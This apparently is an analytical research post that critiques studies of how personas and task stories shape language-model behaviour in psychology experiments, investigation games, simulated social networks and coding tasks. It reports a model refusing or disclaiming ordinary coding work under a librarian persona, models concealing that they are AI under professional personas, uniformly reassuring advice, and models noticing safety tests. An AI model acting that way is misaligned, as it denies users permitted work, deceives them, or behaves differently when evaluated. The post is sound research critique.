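Of these four effects, only anchoring still appeared when the experiment was disguised, and only for invented quantities. Even this may not be a bias, because if a prompt asks about a commodity that doesn't exist and mentions one number, that number is the only information the model has. Bose suggests testing the model on items it has partial knowledge of, since people usually have partial knowledge too.

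Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity test, gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct length of the line and then gave the group's answer, so it had not misread the task. Two Llama models almost never conformed without a persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The sunk-cost prompt said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which makes the complete absence of a sunk-cost effect less surprising.

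The label may work as an instruction, since a prompt that mentions a replication of the Asch experiment strongly hints at what the participant should do. A wrong label would help separate this effect from recognition of the task. If a model conforms when the prompt calls the line task an anchoring study, the word "Asch" cannot be the reason. Bose proposes this test but has not run it.

A model may also recognise an experiment when the prompt leaves out its name. The disguised, familiar version still used Asch's lines, so gpt-oss-120B may have recognised it and answered correctly. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that recognition alone matters less than feared. In a check with four models and two well-known studies, paraphrasing the task or making it anonymous changed the score for matching human results by at most 5.2 percentage points. Models usually recognised the Trust Game,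 in which one player sends money to another and hopes for a return, but did not behave like its human participants. gpt-oss-120B reproduced the human result of another study without recognising it. Cook and colleagues suggested that new stories for the dictator game worked partly by making the models less likely to recall research on it. These results give some reason to doubt that explanation, but they come from different games and models.

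Recognising a famous study also differs from recognising a test as such, which some models mention openly in safety evaluations.

The framing results show why the number of scenarios matters. The effect was larger for invented content (0.79) than for the textbook problem (0.62), which suggests that the model was not just repeating a memorised result. But each figure comes from one scenario, with about 160 responses to each version. A second invented scenario might have given 0.5, and collecting more responses to the first would not reveal that.

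### When the persona contains the answer

Bose's two personas are one sentence each. The agreeable one "values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". In a test of whether someone goes along with a group, these descriptions are close to instructions for how to respond.

The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models. In the named, familiar version, the agreeable persona raised conformity from 83% to 97% in gpt-oss-120B and from 0.4% to 46% in Llama 3.3 70B. When the content was invented, it raised Llama's conformity only to 4%. An experiment with only the familiar version would have shown a large persona effect in Llama, but not that the effect almost disappears on new material.

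In a further experiment, on reciprocity, another participant asked the model for a demanding favour, in some cases after doing the model a favour first. The agreeable persona always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, regardless of the earlier favour. A variance analysis would attribute nearly all the variation to the persona, but this would mainly show that the model follows a sentence about being cooperative and would reveal little about how it treats reciprocity. The same could be true of a "ruthless" persona in a test of harmful behaviour.

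But overlap in wording cannot explain all of the results. The disagreeable persona's description doesn't mention gains, losses or gambles, yet the persona reversed the framing effect when the prompt named the experiment, from 0.62 to −0.32 with the familiar content. The persona may have encouraged the model to do the opposite of what the named experiment usually finds. But it also made the model choose the gamble about half the time in the disguised, familiar version, where the prompt stated no expectation to defy.

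Both personas also made the model refuse less often, which affected which answers Bose could analyse. In the minimal-group experiment, the model had to divide points between its own group and another. With the named, familiar version of the experiment, it refused in 23.8% of runs without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. In the remaining answers, the model somewhat favoured its own group, but less with the disagreeable persona. These comparisons are hard to interpret because refusals removed different shares of the answers from each condition.

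Bose plans to replace the trait words with descriptions of behaviour. For example, a persona could be someone who returns borrowed tools promptly and remembers colleagues' birthdays, and the model would have to infer how that person would act in a group. Adding a persona with only a name would show whether refusals fall because of the character's traits or because the model was given a character at all.

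## Three investigation games with the same rules and different stories

Bose's personas came close to telling the model what to do, so their effects might not carry over to a different task. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by using the same ten personas in three games with the same rules but different stories. The story changed the models' actions far more than the persona did.

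People also respond to how a game is presented. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People cooperated more when experimenters called the game the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game", while the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 play four games of this kind in five settings, such as a summit between heads of state and a chat between friends. The setting mattered more than the payoffs for GPT-3.5, but less for the other two. Wang and colleagues instead kept the decisions the same and compared the effect of the story with that of the persona.

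### One set of rules

Each game has four stages, in which the model works out the general type of problem, the specific problem, where it came from and how to resolve it (or, in the theft game, how it was done). At every turn the model chooses from a menu of four kinds of action: read, talk, test or move to another of six locations. It can use each source of information only once per stage, and each stage has a turn limit. Between stages the program clears everything from the model's context except its last answer.

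| | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Tropical research island | Company | Victorian mansion |
| The model's role | School student | Support engineer | Detective |
| Read | Books and posters | Logs and documentation | Documents and evidence |
| Talk | Characters on the island | Users and experts | Witnesses and suspects |
| Test | Items | Diagnostics | Alibis |
| Characters | 7 | 5 | 7 |
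| Documents | 12 | 12 | 15 |

Each persona represents a learning style. The social persona prefers learning through conversation, the hands-on persona would rather test than read, and the big-picture persona looks for overall patterns. Each has a description of about 80 words and a one- or two-sentence reminder, both the same in every story. Wang and colleagues ran each persona three times on seven scenarios per story, with three models: Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B. That makes 10 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 sessions. All three models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

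### Story against persona

To compare the two factors, Wang and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance, which calculates variance shares much as in the invented example of two models and two personas. For each action, such as reading, it divides the squared variation in that action's share into parts:

$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{story}} + SS_{\text{persona}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{residual}}.$$

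The residual is the variation between observations with the same story and persona.

The story's share was 5 to 31 times the persona's for reading, talking and testing, depending on the action and the model. Persona had the larger share only for moving in Llama, at 0.25 compared with 0.21 for story. Persona still had a statistically significant effect in every case.

The averages show how different the stories were. Each range covers the three models.

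| Share of actions | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

All three models talked most on the island, read most at the company and tested most in the mansion. The small differences in the number of characters can't explain this. If talking were proportional to the number of characters, GPT-4o's rate would have fallen from 29% on the island to about 21% at the company, but it fell to 6%.

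Wang and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they did not estimate how much of the variation is due to the model. A rough estimate is possible from the published averages. Each of these three actions has nine averages, one for each model in each story. The story accounts for 91 to 93% of the variation among them and the model for 6 to 8%. This estimate leaves out all variation between personas and between runs, so it cannot show whether the model matters more than the persona.

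The stated sample size is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that they averaged the three trials, which leaves 70 observations per story (ten personas times seven scenarios) and 210 across the three stories. But they report 630 per model, which is the number of sessions before averaging. The ratio between the story's share and the persona's should be about the same either way, because both have the same denominator, but averaging removes some of the random variation and so raises both shares. If the analysis treated all 630 sessions as independent, it made the weaker persona effects look more certain than they are.

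### How much the choice of personas matters

Wang and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because they expect a factor with ten levels to explain more variance than one with three. A factor with more levels does explain more variance by chance, but how much the levels differ matters more, and most of these persona descriptions contain little about the actions being counted.

For example, only the social persona mentions conversation. If one persona in ten talks more than the rest by $d$, the resulting variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times d^2$. To match the story's effect on talking in GPT-4o, the social persona would have to spend about 31 percentage points more of its actions on talking than the other nine, in every story. If five of the ten personas talked more than the other five, a difference of about 19 points would be enough.

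Other experiments show that a persona can account for most of the variance when it describes the behaviour that the researchers measure. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and included a control with no persona. The models wrote about a day at work and completed an ADHD questionnaire. Persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5% of the variance in other models' ratings of the written accounts.

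A persona can also largely determine how a model acts in a game. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had Llama-3.3-70B forage at one of nine locations, with higher rewards but more predator attacks further out. The personas stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. On average, agents chose location 3.1 with the cautious persona, 7.2 with the risky persona and 4.3 without a persona. The published averages and standard deviations imply that persona accounted for about 87% of the variation between agents. Okada and colleagues picked three well-separated personas from a set of eight because they wanted agents that differed.

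These shares of around 90% again depend on the levels and outcomes the researchers chose. The biologist Richard Lewontin made much the same point about heritability estimates. *Diversity and its causes* explains his argument that the split between genes and environment depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population studied.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026), a paper on clinical decisions by groups of models, cites the result from the three games as a general finding that a task's story explains several times more variance than the persona. I think the evidence supports only a narrower claim, that these three stories changed the models' behavior more than these ten learning styles did.

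### Personas within one story and across stories

Persona's average share of the variance within a single story was highest for the IT fault, at 0.64. This is compatible with a small share across all the stories. Suppose the story accounts for 80 units of variance, the persona for 10 and random variation for 10. The persona's share is 10% across all the stories but 50% within one, because the total no longer includes differences between stories. A within-story share also includes any interaction between persona and story, which Wang and colleagues do not report separately.

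The personas also affected how well the models did. Within a game, success rates ranged from 0% for some personas to 100% for others.

To test whether a persona stays recognisable across stories, Wang and colleagues trained random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, to identify the persona from 16 features of a session. The features included the four action shares, the number of turns per stage and how often the model returned to a location. When training and test sessions came from the same story, the classifiers were right 31.9% of the time, and they recognised the social persona in 90.5% of its sessions on the IT fault. When the test sessions came from a different story, accuracy fell to 10.4%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

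That fall is weaker evidence about the personas than it seems. A classifier trained on the IT story learns to associate a lot of talking with the social persona. On the island every persona talks a lot, and the classifier labelled 96.7% of those sessions as social. In four of the six pairings of a training story with a test story, it labelled at least 71% of sessions as social. The persona may still have made a difference within the new story, but the classifier was judging sessions by the amount of talking that was normal in the old one. A fairer test would subtract each story's average from the features before training.

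The same habit of guessing one persona affects a method that Wang and colleagues propose for choosing personas that carry over to a new story. They rank the personas by how consistently each behaves in two stories, keep the most consistent few, and try to recognise those in the third story. When they kept five personas, accuracy rose in all nine tests, but having fewer personas also makes guessing easier. Someone who always names the same persona is right 10% of the time with ten personas and 20% of the time with five, provided that persona is still among them.

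| Personas kept | Reported gain in accuracy (points) | Gain from always naming one of those kept (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The gains are almost what a classifier would achieve by always giving the same answer. Random sets of five personas did worse, at 13.1% accuracy, but half of all such sets leave out the social persona, which was the answer the classifiers gave most often.

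### The consistency index

The ranking uses a behavioural consistency index, which does allow for differences between stories. For each persona $p$ and story $g$, Wang and colleagues average each of the 16 features $f$ over the sessions. They then subtract the story's average and divide by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{b}_{p,f}^{(g)} = \frac{b_{p,f}^{(g)} - \mu_f^{(g)}}{\sigma_f^{(g)}}.$$

A value of +1 for talking means the persona talks one standard deviation more than usual for that story. Each persona therefore has a profile of 16 numbers in each story. The index is the average correlation between a persona's profiles across the three pairs of stories. It is near 1 if the persona departs from the norm in the same pattern in every story, and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Correlation ignores the overall size of the departures, so a persona with a strong effect in one story and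 a weak one in another can still score highly.

The social persona had the highest average over the three models, at 0.44, and the big-picture persona had the lowest, at −0.13. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels a thousand times, 5% of the results exceeded 0.33 by chance. Such high values presumably arise partly because the features overlap. At least three of them depend on how much a persona talks, so talking more than usual shifts all three together.

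At least five personas exceeded 0.33 in Llama, one did in gpt-oss-120B, and none did in GPT-4o. The decisive persona scored 0.73 in Llama and −0.15 in gpt-oss-120B, so whether a persona carries over seems to depend on the model as well as the wording.

### Removing the action words

Wang and colleagues think that personas carry over when their descriptions contain words that correspond to available actions, as "conversation" does to talking. They call these words behavioural anchors. To test this, they rewrote the social persona without them, replacing "conversation and discussion" with "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and ran 63 sessions of each version on GPT-4o. The index fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

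They describe this as a 95% reduction, but 0.22 was already below the 0.33 that chance can produce. Most of the fall also came from one pair of stories:

| Pair of stories | Original persona | Abstract version |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and IT fault | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Outbreak and theft | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| IT fault and theft | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The amount of talking is clearer evidence. The original persona talked more than usual in all three stories, by 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 standard deviations. With the abstract version, these figures fell to 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15. So the wording mattered, though some of the tendency remained.

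It is less clear which difference in wording was responsible. The new description is both abstract and full of jargon, and GPT-4o may have given it less weight because it was hard to understand. Testing a plain description without action words, such as "someone who likes to work things out with other people's help", would separate the two explanations. The rewrite also changed the reminder the model received at each stage. The original reminder began with an instruction, "Start with conversations to get oriented". Part of the effect may come from removing that instruction, which would be like removing "values group harmony" from a persona in a conformity test.

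Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a persona that likes to examine every available source once. Its index fell from 0.862 to 0.370, a much larger absolute drop than in the first result. Nearly all of the drop was in the two pairs that include the outbreak, while the pair responsible for most of the first result barely changed. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the same persona had an index of about zero in the main results for GPT-4o. They may have calculated the index differently in the second experiment.

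Other evidence for the explanation is weaker than it looks. The number of anchors statistically accounts for 65% of the variation in the index, but in that analysis an anchor is a feature that departs from the norm in the same direction in every story. The index measures nearly the same thing, so the two were almost certain to be related. Wang and colleagues also report that this relationship predicted a fall of 0.22 after the rewrite, close to the observed 0.21. But they made that prediction by counting the two *words* they had removed, whereas they had estimated the relationship from counts of behavioural features.

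Counting action words was a much worse way to predict which personas carry over. The persona that skims and moves on quickly has none of the words on the researchers' list, yet it ranked second on the index. A distinctive style can apparently carry over to a new story without any action words.

Research on models' self-reports gives some support to the broader idea that specific wording matters. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four tasks. Models' answers about a specific intention, such as flipping cards carefully in a card game, predicted their behaviour later in the same conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the tasks. Their answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. However, the link disappeared for some tasks when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.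 Assigning personas made the models' answers more consistent but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

### A fourth game, coded actions and direct orders

Wang and colleagues also predicted the result of a fourth game before trying it. In this game, a kitchen inspector investigates a problem with a dish. They expected more talking than the average of the other three games because writing about cooking often involves people working together. GPT-4o spent 21.3% of its actions on talking, compared with an average of 17.7% in the other three.

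The prediction was correct but easy to satisfy, because the IT story's 6.2% lowers the average and the theft story, at 18.3%, also exceeds it. Predicting the kitchen's rank among the four games, or its mix of all four actions, would have been a harder test. Adding the kitchen barely changed the order of the personas' consistency scores (a rank correlation of 0.952), but half of the story pairs used to calculate the new scores had also been used for the old ones.

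Another experiment replaced the names of the actions with codes, such as ACTION_ALPHA for reading. If GPT-4o had been reacting to the verbs, the differences between stories should have shrunk. Instead, talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions on the island. Testing rose from 18% to 32% in the mansion, though with only seven sessions per story that increase could easily be chance. Reading remained the most common action at the company, at 59%. The verbs alone are therefore unlikely to cause the story effect. The experiment would also have been a good test of the anchor explanation, since the word "conversation" in a persona no longer matched the name of any action, but Wang and colleagues do not report separate results for the social persona.

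Finally, they replaced the personas with orders to make one type of action (reading, talking or testing) at least 60% of the total. The orders increased the chosen action in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points. In the mansion, the order to test had no effect. Wang and colleagues think the crime story had already pushed testing to its limit. But testing made up only about 19% of GPT-4o's actions there, and the model could use each source only once per stage, so a shortage of things to test seems more likely.

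### What else changes with the story

Each story also gives the model a role. A student might ask adults for help in any setting, and an engineer might check the logs, so part of the effect that the analysis attributes to the story may come from the role. The experiment with coded actions does not address this, because the model still played a student, an engineer or a detective.

Job titles can change how a model carries out a task. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same requests with and without a role, such as writing a guideline on heart failure as a cardiologist. The role made the answers more expert in most of the models, but in all eight it reduced compliance with explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 percentage points. These effects are on written answers, so we can't infer from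 them how much the job titles matter in the games.

The settings in Lorè and Heydari's experiment have the same problem, because the summit setting casts the model as a head of state. An experiment could separate the effect of the job from that of the story by having a detective investigate the IT fault and an engineer investigate the theft, with a plain "investigator" in every story for comparison.

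The stories may also change how useful each action is. Checking an alibi and running a diagnostic both count as tests, but one may be more informative than the other. Wang and colleagues argue that the models were following habits rather than adapting sensibly to each game, because the favoured action often did not help. Reading did correlate with success on the IT fault, at about 0.34. On the island, the correlation between talking and success was −0.29 in GPT-4o, −0.13 in gpt-oss-120B (not statistically significant) and +0.18 in Llama. The evidence is mixed, and a negative correlation could also arise because a model that is stuck asks more people. Randomly limiting the number of conversations would show whether talking itself reduces success.

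Three or four stories are also very few for judging how much stories matter in general. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 40 alternative versions of each economic game, all with the same actions, payoffs and role for the other party. In the dictator game, for instance, the recipient is always "Recipient #27". ChatGPT generated the versions, so they may be more alike than 40 stories by different people, but 40 is enough to estimate how much a model's behaviour varies from one story to another.

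Wang and colleagues attribute the models' habits to pretraining, because texts about medicine often describe consultations, texts about IT refer to documentation, and crime stories involve forensic tests. The three models' close agreement fits this explanation. But all three had been through post-training and may have learned the same associations there. The researchers also did not measure how common these associations are in the training text. They could test the explanation by running the games on Llama's pretrained checkpoint, with a few example turns to show the format. If the checkpoint also talked most on the island and read most at the company, post-training could not have caused those habits.

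## Simulated social networks in which several models play each persona

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito compared the model's influence with the persona's in simulated social networks, where agents running on different models comment on one another's posts. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

The personas come from Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, describes it as a platform like Reddit on which only AI agents post. Each persona consists of a real Moltbook agent's name, its short biography and up to five of its earlier posts. One persona, ImmortalEmpyrean, is an analyst of the agent economy. The prompts do not mention which model plays the persona.

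### Rotating the personas

To keep the model's effect separate from that of the characters, Roytburg and Ippolito divided the personas into groups of ten, gave each group to one model, and then ran the simulation again with the groups reassigned. With three models, the assignments might be:

| | Personas 1–10 | Personas 11–20 | Personas 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | gpt-oss | Qwen | Magistral |
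| Run 2 | Qwen | Magistral | gpt-oss |
| Run 3 | Magistral | gpt-oss | Qwen |

Every model plays every group, so differences between the characters largely cancel out when the researchers compare models, as do differences between the models when they compare characters.

The five models were Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B, all open-weight and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers ran 214 simulations:

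| Models in the network | Agents | Combinations of models | Assignments | Random draws of personas | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| 4 (without Gemma) | 40 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 24 |

Each run lasts 100 steps, and about 30% of the agents take a turn in each step. An agent sees up to 20 posts, with recent and much-discussed ones more likely to appear, and then writes a post or a comment.

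An agent that posts more will usually get more comments, whatever it writes. To control for this, every agent publishes one post before the first step. During the run, the program stops a model's agents from posting while their share of all posts is more than 5 percentage points above their share of all agents. The experiment also measures comments per post instead of total comments.

The limit on posting affects the result. In a check without it, GLM-4 wrote 74–83% of all posts, and in a network of three models gpt-oss attracted fewer comments than expected instead of more. The main results therefore concern the appeal of a typical post, and a more prolific model might dominate a network without the limit. The analysis also leaves out agents with fewer than two posts, about a quarter of those in the two- and three-model runs, which could skew the comparison if some models or personas post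 less than others.

### The model's share and the persona's share

gpt-oss received the most comments per agent in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. On average, the same persona got 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss played it and 8.9 when Magistral did. The table gives the share of the variance in comments per post that each factor explains. Each figure comes from a separate regression, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

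| | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Persona | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Run | 35.0% | 21.9% | 4.9% |
| Underlying model, plus the other models present | 27.8% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Underlying model, cross-validated | 6.7% | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| Persona, cross-validated | 6.8% | 2.5% | −7.0% |

For the cross-validated figures, the researchers removed differences between runs, fitted the regression to four fifths of the data, and used it to predict the rest. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

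In the four-model runs, persona explains 5.6% of the variance, but 43 meaningless labels would explain about 5% by chance across the 838 observations, so this is hardly evidence of any effect. In the two-model runs, model and persona explain nearly equal shares in cross-validation. The model explains clearly more than the persona only in runs with three or four models.

That ordering also depends on which models take part. Roytburg and Ippolito repeated the analysis ten times, five on the two-model runs and five on the three-model runs, each time leaving out every run that included a particular model. In the two-model runs, the model explained 25.2% of the variance when Magistral was left out. When GLM-4 was left out, the model explained only 2.3% and the persona explained 13.3%. The persona explained more than the model in three of the ten checks. The paper reports that model selection outweighs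 persona in all ten, but it counts the effect of the other models in the network as part of model selection.

### Why the model's share rises with the mixture

The rising share could mean that models matter more in a more varied network. But some of the rise would happen even if each model's appeal stayed the same.

Suppose a strong model's posts attract two more comments than an average model's and four more than a weak model's. When the average model shares a network with only the strong model, its posts get one comment fewer than the network's mean. When it shares a network with only the weak model, they get one more. These differences cancel out, so the average model seems to have no effect, and its results vary only with the model it is paired with. When all three models share a network, each model's distance from the mean is the same in every run. If everything else contributes 10 units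 of variance, the share of variance attributed to an agent's own model rises from 12.5% with two models per network to 21% with three.

The data partly fit this explanation. Together, an agent's own model and the other models present explain 27.8%, 26.7% and 31.7% of the variance, a much smaller change. The share due to the run also falls, because the two-model runs use ten different pairs, while the four-model runs all use the same four models and so vary less from one another.

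The cross-validated share still rises almost fivefold, which is probably more than this arithmetic alone would produce. The four models include the most popular model in the smaller networks, gpt-oss, and the least popular, Magistral, so a different four might have given a smaller share. Gemma came last in 30 of 39 further runs that included it, even though its posts had done fairly well in the smaller networks.

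### What the writing reveals

To check that the personas affected what the models wrote, the researchers trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. From a single text, the classifiers identified which of the five models wrote it with 92% accuracy (20% by chance) and which of the 43 personas the model was playing with 33% accuracy (2.3% by chance), so the personas did affect the writing.

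The gap shrinks when a classifier has more text. It identified the model 80% of the time and the persona 73% when given all of an agent's posts. A method designed to capture only style identified the model 76% of the time but the persona only 22%. The model seems to show mainly in the style and the persona mainly in the topics, some of which the agent may have taken from the sample posts in its prompt.

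Newer models can recognise such styles without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, its accuracy was at most 35%.

Style and length also account for most of the model's effect on comments. Once a regression includes them, adding the model's identity improves its predictions by only 0.1 percentage points. gpt-oss tends to write longer posts, and adjusting for length roughly halves its advantage.

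### Comments depend on the readers too

Lying or refusing is something an agent does, but the comments it receives are things that other agents do. Psychologists who study groups in which everyone rates everyone else separate the two with the social relations model. In the notation of *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, person $i$'s rating of person $j$ is

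$$y_{ij} = \beta + p_i + t_j + r_{ij}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the average rating, $p_i$ is how favourably $i$ rates people in general, $t_j$ is how favourably people in general rate $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is $i$'s particular liking for $j$. If $y_{ij}$ is instead the number of comments that agent $i$ leaves on agent $j$'s posts, the total number of comments $j$ receives depends on all four terms, so it can change when the readers change, even if $j$ writes the same posts.

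Agents running on different models differed in which posts they commented on. In two-model networks, gpt-oss agents commented on GLM-4's posts 37% less than they would have at random, while Magistral agents commented on them 4% more. Part of GLM-4's low popularity therefore comes from how gpt-oss selects posts to comment on. People, or stronger models, might respond differently to the same posts.

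The agents in a network are not independent observations. They have a limited number of turns, so commenting on one post leaves fewer turns for commenting on others. Reassigning personas also changes ten characters at a time, so a persona that moves from Magistral to gpt-oss gets new neighbours as well as a new model. The comparison between 11.5 and 8.9 comments includes the effect of those neighbours.

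Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured how much such dependence matters. Eight copies of one model talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to spend a public budget, and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers changed by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had not talked. Much of this may come from producing more text, since copies that wrote alone for as long also changed by about 0.7 points more.

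Within a group of eight, the changes had a correlation $\rho$ of at most 0.129. Treating $m$ agents as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

which is about 1.9 for eight agents. With the same correlation, the factor for 40 agents would be about 6. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each network as one observation. By that standard, the four-model result rests on 24 observations rather than 838, and those come from only two draws of personas.

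### A librarian who writes code

Coding tasks measure more directly how a model acts on its persona. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks. Each model did every task five times without a persona and five times with each of three personas. Maya is a thorough engineer, Ron is a minimalist engineer, and Linnea is a research librarian. Linnea was meant to control for prompt length, and her description mentions neither programming nor refusing requests.

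| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed without a persona | 92% | 97% |
| Tests passed as the librarian | 67% | 95% |
| Librarian's responses with a disclaimer, such as not being a programmer | 55 of 60 | 0 of 59 |
| Librarian's responses without any code | 12 of 60 | 0 of 59 |

The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. They predicted an interaction between persona and model, and found one in output length in tokens. The result barely met their threshold (p = 0.008 against 0.0083), but became much clearer when they excluded six GPT-5.5 responses that had hit the length limit. They also tested whether the librarian persona was equivalent to no persona. For Opus, the data contradicted this on both length and correctness. For GPT-5.5, the test was inconclusive, so the preregistered results do not establish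 that the librarian had no effect on that model.

Salomon and colleagues decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after reading the responses, so these results are exploratory. A difference of 55 to 0 is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one persona and two models. The refusals are concentrated in three tasks, two of which Opus refused all five times. These refusals explain most of the fall in Opus's correctness score. If the twelve responses without code had passed the usual 92% of tests, the score would have fallen by about 7 points instead of 25.

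In another exploratory analysis, the researchers treated the twelve tasks, rather than the individual responses, as the independent units. The interaction for correctness was then no longer significant (p = 0.116). The interaction for token length was barely significant, and lost significance when they excluded a task whose prompt had revealed details of the hidden tests.

If neither model gives such disclaimers without the persona, the rate is 92% for Opus as the librarian and 0% in the other three combinations. The persona's main effect is then 46 points, although the persona raises the rate by 92 points in Opus and by 0 in GPT-5.5. A variance analysis would attribute one third of the variance each to persona, model and their interaction, even though the behaviour occurs in only one combination. A study that used only GPT-5.5 would have found no disclaimers, and one that used only Opus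 might have reported them as typical of language models given a librarian persona.

GPT-5.5 did respond to the Ron persona, which shortened its responses by 25%, compared with 30% for Opus. But Ron's description says that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', which is close to an instruction, like the one-sentence personas in Bose's conformity test. With Linnea, Opus had to infer from her occupation that she might not write code.

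### Enactment in more models

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) makes a similar comparison with sixteen open-weight models. Each model answered four questions about its knowledge, such as how it had acquired its expertise. Without a professional persona, the models disclosed that they were AI in over 99% of responses. When given the persona of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or small business owner, they did so in 36%.

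The average for these four personas ranged from 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B to 74.2% in DeepSeek-V3. The sixteen models had looked almost identical with a neutral prompt, so the rate under a reference prompt, which is one way to define a model's disposition, did not predict these differences.

The personas also had different effects in different models. Every model said it was an AI more often as the financial adviser than as the neurosurgeon, but the gap ranged from 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 69 in Gemma-3-4B. The gap was small in Llama-3.1-8B partly because it almost never said it was an AI with any of the personas. Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised the average disclosure rate from 23% to 67%, but the effect on individual models ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90.

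Diep asked every model the same questions, so the wording could not contribute to the differences between them. *RealityTest* (2026) varied how users ask whether they are talking to an AI. In text conversations, the wording explained 26% of the variance and the model explained 18%.

A persona may also have little effect because the model would have acted the same way without it. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having six models play the characters in 40 stories. At each important decision, they compared the character's action with the same model's action when the prompt kept only the character's name, location and memories. Another model rated how forceful each action was and how forceful it should be for that persona.

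In about three quarters of decisions, the model's action without the persona already fitted the character. Adding the persona changed the action to a fitting one in 7% of decisions with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16–18% with the other five models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can act differently even when the prompt stays the same. When the persona called for something other than the model's default, Gemini followed the persona 36% of the time and the others 54–68%.

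A model could express a persona's views accurately and still not act on them. In one story, Claude Sonnet 5 played a woman who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. It expressed her views perfectly in every interview, but when the persona called for a forceful act, it backed down, as it did without the persona.

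## The same personas before and after post-training

Claude Opus 4.8 added disclaimers when it played a librarian and GPT-5.5 did not, but that comparison cannot show why. The two companies used different pretraining text and different post-training, and outsiders can test only the finished models. Some developers release intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model. Researchers can give all of these checkpoints the same personas and questions, which makes training stage a factor in the experiment.

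*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) shows what the extra checkpoints add. The study compared human replies to 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model classified 91% to almost 100% of each model's replies as reassuring, compared with 46% of the human replies. The three models are so similar that comparing them doesn't show where their tendency to reassure came from.

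The checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are more informative. On a larger set of situations, 26.9% of the pretrained checkpoint's replies were reassuring. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses and brought the share to 70.2%. The share reached 78.2% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse response, and was 74.0% in the final model.

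A before-and-after comparison can still mislead about the cause of a change. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured cognitive biases on a scale from −1 to 1. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The pretrained versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03 on this test. After fine-tuning on different datasets, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. These scores alone don't establish that the datasets caused the gap, though that is the obvious explanation.

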